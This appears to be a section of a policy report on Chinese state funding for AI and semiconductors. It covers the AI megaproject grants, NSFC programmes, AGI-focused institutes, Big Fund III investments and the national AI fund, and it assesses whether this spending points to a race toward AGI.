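- **A safety service.** Three teams will compete to build tools that catch invented citations, impossible experiments and other errors by AI models.

The agents have to propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. The office wants each to succeed in at least 95 per cent of its main tasks, attract at least 30,000 scientific users and contribute to at least five scientific breakthroughs, all within two years. Each agent must also connect to a shared system that can assign work to agents from different fields.

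A shared system of agents that can do research in many fields would be more general than anything the ministry sought in 2018. Still, the office chose nine fields for the agents: chemistry, high-energy physics, crop and animal breeding, diagnosis, drug discovery, biological structures, materials, earth science and quantum technology. The list leaves out AI research, which a government racing to AGI would have good reason to automate first, because faster progress there would speed up everything after it. A government interested in industrial upgrading would want better drugs, crops and materials.

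This interest in science also goes back several years. The 2022 round had a section on it, and in spring 2023 the science ministry and the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which funds basic research, launched a separate programme called AI for Science. *Special Project of AI for Science Unveiled* (Li, 2023) lists drug discovery, gene research, breeding and new materials among the programme's priorities, which are much the same as those in 2026.

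The working rules changed more than the subject did. Teams now have two years instead of three to five, and they must help integrate their results into systems run by designated lead institutions. Every task now needs four yuan of matching funds for each yuan from the state. This lets the state support more research with its own money, but it has to choose among teams that already have other funding. Officials who wanted a particular breakthrough at any price would be more likely to fund it in full. The reorganisation may not have caused all these changes, and the earlier rules may still apply in other batches.

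The 2026 call omits basic theory, but it is only a first batch, so the omission doesn't prove that the programme has dropped the subject. The word "public" in the guideline's title also implies that the office has other, unpublished calls. The published part is fairly open. Applicants must log in to read the full guide, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), but the ministry restricted the 2022 guideline in the same way. Foreign scientists who work for institutions in mainland China may lead projects, which the state would be unlikely to allow for research it wanted to hide.

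### Small grants with "general" in the title

NSFC funds more basic work through its Major Research Program on Explainable and Generalizable Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Methods. The program seeks methods whose answers people can understand and that work beyond the data and problems they were built for. The Chinese for "generalizable" includes *tongyong*, the term that makes official references to AGI so ambiguous. Here it seems to have the modest meaning, since the main problems the program identifies in current AI are that it breaks easily, needs too much data and can't be explained.

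Some of the research lines are more ambitious. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) includes a project to design a general-purpose large model that stores its memories separately from the part that reasons. Today's language models mix the two in the same parameters, and separating them might make it easier to add knowledge without retraining the whole model. Researchers must test the design by training a model from scratch, with at least 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (short pieces of text). NSFC was paying to test an idea at a much smaller scale than the model DeepSeek had released a month before the guide came out, which had 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

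Another line is "brain-inspired" AI, in which artificial neurons copy the low energy use and branching structure of real ones. A third, on "humanlike" learning, would have agents explore a physical environment and learn common sense about it, such as cause and effect. NSFC offered about 3 million yuan for a project in either line, but it planned only about six such grants for nine research lines, which also included rare diseases, chemical reactions and virtual cells. One or both of these two lines might therefore have received nothing.

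The whole 2025 round comes to between 48 and 60 million yuan in direct research costs, over three or four years:

| Type of project | Number planned | Direct costs for each |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | About 15 | 400,000 yuan |
| Larger projects building on earlier results | About 6 | 3 million yuan |
| Integrated projects | About 3 | 8–12 million yuan |

Applications are also prominent here. NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023) already emphasized medicine, biology, physics and materials. In January 2024, the foundation opened a separate call for generative AI, *生成式人工智能基础研究专项项目申请指南*. It offered six one-year grants of 500,000 yuan for work on topics including more efficient training and keeping models in line with human values.

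Local governments use the term AGI more freely. Shanghai has a basic research programme called "AGI large models", run with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025) lists topics that include robots that teach themselves new skills and models that keep improving after release. Both are serious AGI topics, and the city offered up to two grants per topic, each worth 500,000 yuan (then about 69,000 dollars) for the first year.

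In other cases the "AGI" label means very little. A centre under the education ministry set up a fund with the chip designer Moore Threads and another company for "AGI innovation" on Chinese chips. The centre's *中国高校产学研创新基金-基于国芯算力驱动AGI创新研究专项申请指南说明* (2025) lists smart manufacturing, transport, farming and medicine among its subjects, and offers each project at most 250,000 yuan in research money. A chip company benefits when universities use its products, whether or not anyone involved expects AGI.

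Central grants for general AI are small, even on a generous count. The megaproject's 2022 money for young scientists and the entire 2025 NSFC round total about 90 to 100 million yuan, and much of that pays for work other than general AI.

### Institutes that aim at general intelligence

State-backed institutes have gone further than the grant programmes in making AGI a goal. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018, has had support from the science ministry and the Beijing city government. It took up large models early, announcing WuDao 2.0 in June 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Huang Tiejun, who has led the academy for much of its existence, describes three possible routes to general intelligence: large models trained on data, embodied systems that learn by acting, and machines that copy the nervous system. The academy works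 on all three, and its researchers have built a detailed simulation of a tiny worm's nervous system, muscles and body.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, is more doubtful about language models. Its director, Zhu Songchun, left the University of California, Los Angeles, to run it. Zhu compares AI trained on huge amounts of data to a parrot, which repeats what it hears. He would rather build something like a crow, which can work out how to crack a nut by dropping it in front of passing cars. The institute therefore develops agents that have goals of their own and learn from a few experiences in a simulated world. In 2024 it presented a virtual child called Tong Tong.

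The case for the embodied and brain-inspired routes is that people learn to speak and reason from far less text than a language model needs, using a brain that runs on very little power. A child also learns about objects by dropping them and about other people by dealing with them. But language models have so far been far more capable than systems built by either alternative route. They can also do many things that critics once thought would require a different design, such as writing software and proving theorems.

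*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), a CSET study, shows that many Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone can lead to general intelligence, and that the state supports other approaches. Its companion, *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), describes a programme to deploy embodied AI across Wuhan in industry, commerce and the supervision of social life. CSET's researchers see the programme as another path to AGI, because the systems would learn from the real world as they worked.

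The Wuhan case is hard to interpret because the same systems would be useful without AGI. A factory gains from better production planning whether or not the software becomes more general, and a city government may want to supervise its residents more closely for reasons unrelated to AGI. CSET's reading would be more convincing if Wuhan paid for something that made sense only as a step toward AGI, such as a costly experiment with no local user.

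Public money for the two Beijing institutes and the total cost of the Wuhan programme are harder to trace than the megaproject's funding. This gap in the evidence matters because one large, long-term grant to an institute devoted to AGI would outweigh all the small grants described above. Zhu evidently wanted much more than the state was giving. In 2023, as a member of China's national political advisory body, he proposed that the country treat AGI as the modern equivalent of "two bombs, one satellite", which suggests that the leadership had not already done so.

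### Whether a grant shows that anyone expects success

A funder can support a line of research while expecting it to fail. Suppose an agency gives 3 million yuan to each of ten rival approaches to general intelligence, and thinks each has a 10 per cent chance of working. It would expect each one to fail, but if their chances are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. The brain-inspired grants fit this reasoning, but they also fit a much lower estimate of the chance of success, since the research may improve chips or medicine even if it never leads to AGI.

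A government determined to reach a goal may back several approaches at once, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project when it built full-scale plants for both uranium and plutonium. Chinese agencies, by contrast, have mostly given the alternatives to language models only enough money for small research teams. The known grants look more like a hedge than a race to build AGI. They are also consistent with ordinary science policy, in which a large country supports some work on every major question in a field.

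The Politburo did not choose the megaproject's research topics one by one. Outside experts help to draft the guidelines, and the 2022 rules generally barred those experts from applying for money in that round. A task on spiking neural networks is therefore better evidence of what some Chinese scientists find promising than of what Xi Jinping expects. The leadership's view is more likely to affect the programme's overall size, and planned central funding fell by 46 per cent between the 2018 and 2022 rounds.

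The state's response to an early success would be more informative about its leaders' expectations than the first grant. After ChatGPT showed what foundation models could do, the science ministry could have picked the best of the eight teams in its 2022 foundation-model task and multiplied their budgets. The public part of the 2026 round has no task for training a frontier model. By then, however, companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were training such models at their own expense, so the state had less need to pay for this work, whatever its leaders thought about AGI.

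## Big Fund III and the money for chips

China's chip industry gets far more public money than its AI researchers do. The four megaproject rounds with published budgets total 2.44 billion yuan, while Big Fund III has 344 billion yuan of registered capital, about 140 times as much. China set up the fund on 24 May 2024, and Gao (2024), in *Beijing answers Biden’s CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III*, calls it the country's largest chip investment fund to date.

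Big Fund III has 19 shareholders, led by the finance ministry, and all of them are state-owned or parts of the state. According to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024), an arm of China Development Bank holds 10.47 per cent and a Shanghai state group 8.72 per cent. The six big state banks pledged a third of the capital, and none of them had invested in the earlier Big Funds. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, lists pledges of 21.5 billion yuan from each of the four biggest, 20 billion from the Bank of Communications and 8 billion from the Postal Savings Bank.

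Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund III' Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024) notes that the fund's third phase has fewer local investors and more central planning than the earlier ones. That makes it better evidence of national policy than a provincial AI project. The arrival of banks as investors is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the leadership urgently wanted a bigger fund or just that local governments had less money to give.

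### Three phases since 2014

| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founded** | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 |
| **Capital** | 138.7 billion yuan | 204.1 billion yuan | 344 billion yuan |
| **Main purpose** | Build up chip factories and leading companies | Fill gaps in the supply chain while still funding factories | Equipment, materials, packaging and AI chips, with a large factory added in 2026 |
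| **Position in early 2026** | Selling its stakes | Buying and selling | Buying |

Phase I invested in 23 companies, according to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). They included SMIC and Hua Hong, which make chips designed by other companies, and YMTC, which makes NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and computers. Phase II's largest single investment was 1.5 billion dollars in SMIC. Phase II also holds about 8.7 per cent of CXMT, China's main producer of DRAM, the working memory of computers.

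The results were mixed. Lim (2024), in *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*, counts SMIC and YMTC among the successes. In 2023 SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone, which surprised American officials, who had expected export controls to prevent it. YMTC was close to challenging its American and South Korean rivals when Washington put it on a trade blacklist in December 2022. But Gao reports that years of failure to replace American chips frustrated China's top leaders.

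In 2022 the anti-corruption authorities began investigating Ding Wenwu, the fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, who had run the company that manages its investments. Prosecutors charged Lu with bribery in March 2024. Both men were still awaiting trial in early 2026, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*. Investors quoted there expected the scandal to make Phase III more cautious and limit it to "chokepoints", the materials, machines and core technologies that China can't easily make for itself.

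Hongxin, a company backed by Wuhan's city government, was the industry's most notorious failure. It hoped to rival Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, but closed in June 2021, after three years, without having sold a chip.

The older phases are now selling some of their holdings, which makes the state's total support harder to add up. In September 2025 Phase III agreed to invest up to 450 million yuan in a subsidiary of the equipment maker Piotech. Two months later Phase I announced that it would sell up to 3 per cent of Piotech itself. Yicai's *China’s Big Fund Plans USD421 Million Sell-Off in Chip Firms Piotech, Yandong* (2025) valued that stake at 2.6 billion yuan. If Phase I sold all of it at that price, the sale raised almost six times the most that Phase III had agreed to invest in the subsidiary.

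### From shareholders to factories

Big Fund III invests mainly through smaller funds. One of them, Guotou Jixin, buys stakes in makers of equipment and materials. It has 71 billion yuan of capital, 99.9 per cent of it from Big Fund III, according to TrendForce's *China's “Big Fund III” Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025). Another, Huaxin Dingxin, began with packaging and chip designs. DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund Phase 3* put Phase III's initial investments at 160 billion yuan. If that sum covers these two funds, Huaxin Dingxin has roughly 90 billion. Another 60 billion went to the national AI fund, which would leave about 124 billion yuan of Big Fund III's registered capital with no publicly known purpose.

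In the Piotech deal, the finance ministry and the other shareholders pay into Big Fund III, Big Fund III pays into Guotou Jixin, and Guotou Jixin buys shares in the subsidiary, Piotech Jianke. If every shareholder contributes in proportion to its stake, about 76 million of the 450 million yuan comes from the finance ministry, which holds 17 per cent, and about 149 million from the six banks. Piotech Jianke makes machines for hybrid bonding, which joins stacked chips directly to one another. Manufacturers can use hybrid bonding for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data.

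In its largest disclosed purchase, Guotou Jixin bought 800 million yuan of the 1.5 billion yuan in new shares that AMEC, another equipment maker, sold in June 2026, according to CITIC Securities' report on the issue. A month later it bought a stake in Shenyang Zhengxin, whose subsidiary had acquired control of Compart, a Singapore supplier of gas-flow parts for chipmaking machines. 券商中国's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026) reports the purchase but not the price. The fund also owns a quarter of Nantong Crystal, which makes synthetic quartz for photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern (DQIndia's *China’s Big Fund Phase III invests in lithographic material related company*).

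Phase III's largest disclosed deal is for a mature chip factory. Hua Hong announced it within a month of an August 2026 TrendForce report that drew on the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei and described Phase III as a clear departure from paying for such factories. Huaxin Dingxin agreed to put 625.5 million dollars, about 4.2 billion yuan, into a new Hua Hong plant in Wuxi for a 15 per cent stake (陈, 2026, *华虹宏力及子公司拟合计逾21亿美元增资无锡三期 建12英寸特色工艺晶圆产线*). A company registry had recorded the new shareholders by early October (每日经济新闻, 2026, *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股*).

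The Wuxi plant will use "specialty" processes, which adapt older manufacturing methods to particular products. It will make logic and radio chips, image sensors and memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, according to Securities Times's *半导体巨头，拟大手笔扩产* (2026). The project costs 6.95 billion dollars, and production should start in December 2027. An AI data centre needs some chips of this kind, but other chips limit how large a model China can train.

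Phase II of the Big Fund made a similar investment in an earlier Hua Hong plant in Wuxi, of which it owns 29 per cent. The South China Morning Post puts the Big Fund's contribution to that plant at 1.165 billion dollars and the total cost at 6.7 billion. Phase III is paying about half as much towards a plant of similar cost.

The deals disclosed by late 2026 divide as follows:

| Purpose | Recipients | Disclosed sum | Connection to frontier AI |
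|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Piotech Jianke, AMEC, Shenyang Zhengxin | 1.25 billion yuan for the first two | Piotech Jianke's machines can help make HBM; the rest serves chipmaking generally |
| Materials | Nantong Crystal | Not disclosed | General |
| Packaging and chip designs | Juhe Microelectronics, Tiansui Xinyuan | 300 million yuan for Tiansui | Juhe's packaging joins several small chips into one, as many AI processors do; Tiansui's designs are for car cameras and displays |
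| Factories | Hua Hong's new Wuxi plant | About 4.2 billion yuan | Slight |
| Memory makers | No known direct stake | None | None |
| AI processors and networking | YunSilicon, TsingMicro, Aijieko Xin | Not disclosed | Mostly direct, though TsingMicro also makes chips for personal devices |
| National AI fund | The fund itself | 60.06 billion yuan | Depends on what the fund buys |

The three AI chip companies received their money from what TrendForce calls Phase III's AI computing arm. That arm is probably the national AI fund. If so, the 60 billion already includes those investments.

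Excluding that transfer, the disclosed investments total about 5.8 billion yuan, or 1.7 per cent of Big Fund III's registered capital. Hua Hong accounts for nearly three-quarters of this, and the one investment tied to HBM for about 8 per cent. The true total is certainly higher, since several prices are undisclosed and a private company has little reason to publicise a new state shareholder when that might attract American sanctions. It is also hard to find out how much the shareholders have paid in. The banks have ten years to pay, and if the other shareholders pay at the same pace, the fund will receive about 34 billion yuan a year. If China spent the same share of its GDP as the Manhattan Project took at its peak, it would spend about 16 times that amount each year.

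### Chip money from other sources

Big Fund III is one of several ways the state pays for chips. Gao reports that Shenzhen's government has supported several factories that could supply Huawei. Shanghai raised the capital of its own chip fund to 6 billion yuan in early 2026 (TrendForce's *Shanghai IC Fund III Reportedly Expands 11-Fold to RMB 6B* (2026)). Wuxi's investment company holds 20 per cent of the new plant there, and a China Development Bank company that carries out the 2025 policy-bank scheme holds another 14 per cent.

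Other state-linked investors set up funds in the summer of 2026. In June, chip companies including CXMT formed a fund of 3.91 billion yuan (Cao, 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*). In July, the state insurer China Life agreed to supply 4.999 billion of the 5 billion yuan in another (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*). Feng (2026), in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*, connects these funds with Beijing's call for "patient capital", money whose owners will wait years for a return.

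The stock market now provides far more money than all of this. In July 2026 CXMT offered about 6.69 billion new shares at 8.66 yuan each, according to its listing notice. The sale would raise about 58 billion yuan, ten times the total of Phase III's disclosed deals outside the national AI fund. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026) attributes the wider wave of chip listings to demand for AI computing.

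Manufacturers build HBM from DRAM, so CXMT's offering shows that the part of the memory industry closest to frontier AI can raise large sums from investors who want a profit. The lack of a known Phase III stake in that part of the industry therefore doesn't show that the leadership thinks it unimportant. Similarly, YMTC began a 2.9-billion-dollar expansion in September 2025 with money from Hubei's state investors and none from the Big Fund, according to DIGITIMES's coverage page *China's Big Fund*.

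### Whether chip spending points to AGI

The state started the Big Fund series in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, with the goal of producing 40 per cent of the chips China needed by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. The later phases followed American pressure. Phase II opened in 2019, during the first Trump administration's trade war. Phase III came 19 months after the export controls of October 2022, which MERICS, a German research institute on China, calls a major shift because they covered the whole country rather than only named companies. The third phase is 2.5 times the size of the first, but China's economy roughly doubled over the same decade, so the fund has grown only a little faster than the economy.

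China had many other reasons to want chips. During the pandemic, carmakers had to cut production because they couldn't get enough of them. Phones, missiles and radar need them too. An analyst might therefore think the fund was 95 per cent likely if the leaders were racing to AGI and 85 per cent likely if they wanted industrial upgrading. If she put the chance of a race at 20 per cent before learning of the fund, she should now put it at about 22 per cent.

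This reasoning is arguably too dismissive. Even a Chinese government that expected AGI couldn't simply build enormous data centres, because the United States has blocked sales to China of Nvidia's best processors and the most advanced chipmaking machines. More money for data centres would mostly push up the price of the few good chips available. It would make more sense to spend on chip production first and on training later. That strategy would produce a large chip fund and fairly modest AI clusters, which is roughly what China has.

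The argument explains why the size of the fund can't rule out a race to AGI, but it doesn't make the fund evidence for one. A government interested only in industry would also have started by replacing chips it could no longer buy. A government racing to AGI should differ in what it buys, concentrating on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), advanced logic (processors with the smallest and most efficient circuits), and the machines needed to make both.

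Some of the evidence fits that description. In 2024 brokers at Huaxin Securities expected HBM to be among Phase III's targets (Asia Business Daily's *China Establishes 'Largest Ever' Semiconductor Fund... Countering US Pressure*), and Piotech Jianke makes machines for it. In June 2025 DIGITIMES reported that the fund would concentrate on lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, and on chip-design software. China's weakness in both is a serious problem for its efforts to make advanced processors, but also for the rest of its chip industry.

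The Wuxi plant is hard to reconcile with a race, since the money could have gone to SMIC's most advanced production lines or to HBM. The plant may not be an exception, as DIGITIMES reported in November 2026 that Phase III was moving from targeted investments towards large factories and purchases of equipment companies. Still, SMIC has its own revenue and other state backers, so the state could be giving advanced logic chips priority in a larger plan while the Big Fund leaves SMIC and those backers to fund them.

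Phase III has also moved slowly. Its first disclosed deal outside the national AI fund came almost 16 months after its founding. Chinese equipment takes years to develop and then has to be proven in a working factory. YMTC, which has had a decade of state support, hopes to buy up to 70 per cent of the tools for its next plant from Chinese suppliers, according to *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026). If Chinese leaders expected AGI in 2027 or 2028, most of Phase III's investments would come too late to help. The same investments would make sense if they expected it in the late 2030s, or if they had no particular view and wanted an industry that Washington couldn't shut down.

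## The national AI investment fund and government venture capital

In January 2025 Big Fund III committed 60 billion yuan, a little over a sixth of its registered capital, to a new fund that can invest only in AI. The industry and finance ministries set up this national AI fund to speed up strategic investment in AI infrastructure and advanced technologies, according to *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (Ma and Tan, 2025).

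The fund is a limited partnership, in which limited partners supply the money and a manager decides how to invest it. *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (zhangxinyue, 2025) names Big Fund III as the only limited partner. Big Fund III supplies all but about 60 million of the fund's 60.06 billion yuan. The manager, a state-backed Shanghai company called Guozhi Investment, supplies the remaining 0.1 per cent. The finance ministry indirectly holds roughly 10 billion yuan of the fund through its stake in Big Fund III.

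zhangxinyue also writes that Big Fund III has already put in the full 60 billion, but it may not have had that much to give. If all its shareholders paid at the ten-year pace allowed to the banks, it would have received only about 23 billion yuan by January 2025. More likely, it promised the whole sum and hands it over as the AI fund needs it.

Zhang Jianhua, the MIIT official who oversees the AI fund, described its plans at a conference in Shenzhen in April 2025. According to Cao's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, Zhang said it would invest in computing power, algorithms (including AI models), data and applications. That covers almost any AI business, and money spent on computing could go straight back to the chip industry. Zhang singled out embodied AI, mainly robots, as an "effective path for the commercialisation of AI". The fund will time its robotics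 investments partly by how close the products are to market. These are the priorities of an industrial investor, and neither account of the speech mentions AGI.

### What the fund has bought

On 19 October 2026 Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, told a press conference that the fund had backed a group of good projects, but didn't name them. Three days later a trade tally, 新浪网's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), listed about 16 deals. It drew on press reports and the business registry, which lists ten of the companies. The disclosed investments totalled about 5.4 billion yuan, or 9 per cent of the fund, 21 months after it opened.

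The business news outlet Caixin's (财新网) *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) has a much shorter list of three disclosed direct investments: about 980 million yuan in DeepSeek, 1.4 billion in the video generator Kling, and an unstated sum in Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) gives the same figure for Kling.

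Company filings and registry changes show that three is too low:

- **iFlytek**, a listed company known for speech recognition and education products, names the fund among its ten largest shareholders in its half-year report for 2026. The fund holds 19,174,374 shares, or 0.80 per cent.
- **Aijieko Xin**, a Beijing chip designer, added the fund as a shareholder in July 2026, as 每日经济新闻 reported. TrendForce had attributed this investment to Big Fund III's "AI computing arm", so that arm does seem to be the national AI fund.
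- **Shiyuan Technology**, a Shenzhen AI software company, added the fund in November 2026, after the tally came out, according to a registry report on 新浪网.

Neither registry change includes a price, which is the main reason the disclosed total is too low. When the fund joined Aijieko Xin, the company's registered capital rose from about 5.28 million yuan to 5.41 million. The extra 130,000 yuan is the face value of the new shares, and investors in a promising start-up usually pay many times that. The new shares make up about 2.4 per cent of the enlarged company. If the fund bought all of them at a hypothetical company valuation of 1 billion yuan, it paid about 24 million, more than 180 times the amount in the registry. At Shiyuan, the fund shared the new stock with at least one other investor, so outsiders can't work out even the size of its stake from the rise in capital.

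iFlytek's shares closed at 40.30 yuan on 31 August 2026 (文, 2026, *成交3002万元！科大讯飞今年首次回购股份， 出手价处于最近3个月支撑位附近*), so the fund's stake was worth about 773 million yuan that day. The fund may have paid more or less than that.

The table sorts eleven of the fund's investments by type. It includes YunSilicon and TsingMicro because TrendForce also attributes investments in them to the AI computing arm.

| Type | Companies | Known sums or stakes |
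|---|---|---|
| Language models | DeepSeek, Moonshot, iFlytek | About 980 million yuan for DeepSeek; iFlytek stake worth about 773 million at the August 2026 share price |
| Video generation | Kling | 1.4 billion yuan |
| Robots | Deep Robotics, Galbot | 3.81 per cent of Deep Robotics |
| Security | Chaitin | 8.95 per cent |
| AI chips | Aijieko Xin; probably YunSilicon and TsingMicro | No price disclosed |
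| Other software | Shiyuan Technology | No price disclosed |

The investments are spread across the whole industry, much as Zhang promised, but the known money is concentrated in companies that build large models. DeepSeek and Kling account for 2.4 billion of the tally's 5.4 billion yuan. The size of an investment tends to become public when the company is famous or has a listed parent, as Kling does, so the full portfolio probably leans less towards models than the known sums do.

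Not every company in the first row is trying to build AGI. iFlytek has its own large language model, but it also sells learning tablets, translation devices and software for hospitals and local governments. DeepSeek and Moonshot are the clearest examples of frontier labs in the portfolio.

Those two investments, and the one in Kling, also fit poorly with the fund's official instructions. zhangxinyue reports that the fund should invest early and in small companies, and Chen quotes Xi Jinping giving financiers the same advice in July 2026. Yet investors valued each of the three at more than 100 billion yuan. Someone evidently decided to make an exception for leading model developers, which is better evidence of interest in frontier AI than anything in the fund's mandate.

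### A long life and a slow start

The fund's 13-year life runs until early 2038. That length probably reflects the time a fund needs to find companies, let them grow and sell its shares, rather than a forecast by the ministries of when AI will pay off. Another state fund, the China Internet Investment Fund, led a 600-million-yuan investment in the voice company Unisound in 2018 and waited seven years for it to list in Hong Kong. Beijing's city government has announced a 15-year fund for AI and robotics, and a fund in Shenzhen that covers AI and other technologies will last ten years.

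A fund's pace of investment is better evidence of whether China's leaders expect AGI soon than its lifespan is, because a long-lived fund can still spend quickly. If the leaders expected AGI by 2028, they could have told Guozhi to invest all its money in the first year and still given it until 2038 to sell its stakes.

Funds like the AI fund usually buy in their early years and sell later. A similar fund for China's central state-owned companies has five years to invest, extendable by up to two, and then eight years to manage and sell its holdings. On a five-year schedule, the AI fund would have invested about 21 billion yuan by October 2026, compared with about 8 billion if it invested evenly over 13 years. Even if undisclosed deals double the known total, it has invested only about half of the 21 billion.

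This pace is fairly normal for a Chinese state fund, though it looks slow for a government in a race. The China Internet Investment Fund has a planned size of 100 billion yuan and had only 30.1 billion of paid-in capital after more than nine years. It has made about ten investments a year, compared with about nine for the AI fund. The AI fund is therefore choosing companies at an ordinary rate but committing little money to each, relative to its size. It may speed up, since the Kling, Aijieko Xin and Shiyuan deals all became public between July and November 2026.

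Part of the delay was also outside the managers' control, because a fund can buy new shares only when a company wants to sell them. The DeepSeek deal was part of that company's first funding round.

AI companies also had plenty of money from other sources. Yicai's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) reports that the sector raised more than 300 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. The AI fund's disclosed investments over 21 months come to less than 2 per cent of that. A leader who expected AGI soon might reasonably have decided that the labs needed chips or electricity more than they needed another investor. The fund's slow start is therefore some evidence that leaders did not see AGI as urgent, but weaker evidence than it would be if the labs had been short of cash.

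### The larger funds around it

Two months after the AI fund opened, the head of the NDRC, Zheng Shanjie, announced the much larger national venture capital guidance fund. According to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*, the new fund aims to mobilise a trillion yuan over 20 years. The headline is misleading, because AI is only one of many technologies the fund covers. Spread evenly, the money comes to 50 billion yuan a year, of which AI would get some 12 billion if it received about a quarter. China would spend more than 40 times that amount on AI each year if it matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

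The guidance fund has three tiers. The national fund invests in three regional funds, which invest in companies and in smaller funds. A subsidiary of a large state financial group manages the Beijing-area fund, a state investment company manages the one for the Yangtze delta around Shanghai, and Shenzhen's venture capital company manages the one for the southern coast. China Daily reported that by December 2025 the three regional funds had signed letters of intent with 49 smaller funds and 27 projects, and that they planned to set up 600 smaller funds in all. If the regional funds divided 150 billion yuan equally among 600 funds, each would get 250 million yuan. Spreading the money this widely would be a reasonable way to find young companies in many industries, but a very inefficient way to pay for a frontier lab's computing.

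The fund for central state-owned companies is similarly broad, with targets that include aerospace, quantum technology, advanced equipment and new forms of energy as well as AI. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Oct. 31)* (2025) puts its initial size at 51 billion yuan. The state investment company that manages the fund plans to supply about 15 billion of that.

City and provincial funds are more numerous than national ones and more closely tied to local industry. Beijing's fund is 100 billion yuan, and the city also planned to put 10,000 robots to work within three years. Shenzhen announced 10 billion yuan for AI and robotics, and Guangdong province announced more than 23 billion through various funds.

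Guangzhou's 20-billion-yuan fund, announced in April 2026, shows how these arrangements work. Song (2026), in *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*, reports that the city will pay no more than 35 per cent, and the city and its districts together no more than 40 per cent, so at least 12 billion yuan must come from elsewhere. Guangzhou wants to become a global centre for "vertical" models, which specialise in a single industry and are thus nearly the opposite of AGI. It hopes to have hundreds of them by 2030. The fund also has to earn at least 4 per cent a year, which favours companies that already have customers and makes it hard to back research that will probably fail.

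Government-owned companies in Guangzhou managed more than 500 funds at the end of 2025. Nearly 200 of them, together worth over 160 billion yuan, listed AI as a main area of investment. Adding that figure to estimates of AI spending would be a mistake, because a fund that lists AI may put most of its money into other areas.

Smaller cities are more specialised still. One week's announcements, collected in 姚 (2026), *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金*, included a 1-billion-yuan AI fund in Shenyang, a centre of heavy industry in the north-east. It will invest in robots and in AI for manufacturing, with an emphasis on machinery, medicine and cars. Another fund on the list, in Hunan province, also has a target of 1 billion yuan and is for intelligent weighing scales and other measuring instruments. It is also meant to help the city of Hengyang build an industrial park for these instruments.

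Some city money does go to model developers and speculative research. State-backed investors in Hangzhou put hundreds of millions of yuan into 01.AI, founded by the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026). In November 2026 Beijing's municipal AI fund bought into Liangzi Yongxian, a six-month-old company working on AI and quantum computing (证券时报's *北京AI产投基金入股量子涌现 后者含AI及量子计算业务* (2026)). These deals are consistent with a race to AGI, but also with a hedge or with a city's wish to have a famous technology company.

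### What government investors chose before ChatGPT

News reports give only scattered examples of what these funds buy. The most thorough study is *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which Stanford SCCEI summarised in a brief. The study combines two commercial investment databases with the registration records of more than 80 million Chinese businesses, and covers 1,863 government funds and 45,419 companies from 2000 to mid-2023.

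The money was hard to trace because government funds put 73 per cent of it into other funds, many of which invested in further funds. The researchers followed it through up to four layers of ownership and linked more than 90 per cent of it to companies that make or sell something.

Their headline figure is 912 billion dollars across all industries, which they describe in one place as the amount the funds invested over a decade and in another as the funds' total capital. The second description fits their other numbers better. They find that 184 billion dollars, or 23 per cent of the money invested, went to AI companies, which implies that the funds invested about 800 billion in total.

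Even the 184 billion is probably too high as a measure of AI spending. The researchers classed a company as an AI firm if its registered description included terms such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation". About 1.4 million firms qualified, of which 9,623 received government venture capital. (Stanford SCCEI's brief mistakenly describes all 1.4 million as recipients.) MIIT counted just over 6,600 AI companies in the whole country in June 2026. Unless thousands of AI companies had disappeared by then, MIIT wouldn't regard many of the 9,623 as AI companies. CSET estimated for 2018 that guidance funds put at most a few billion dollars a year into private companies' AI work, and warned that even this might be too high.

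The broad definition matters less for comparing government with private investors, because the researchers applied it to both. They measured each company's output by the number of AI software products it had made, and compared companies that had venture capital with those that had none:

| Difference from AI firms without venture capital | Government-backed | Privately backed |
|---|---|---|
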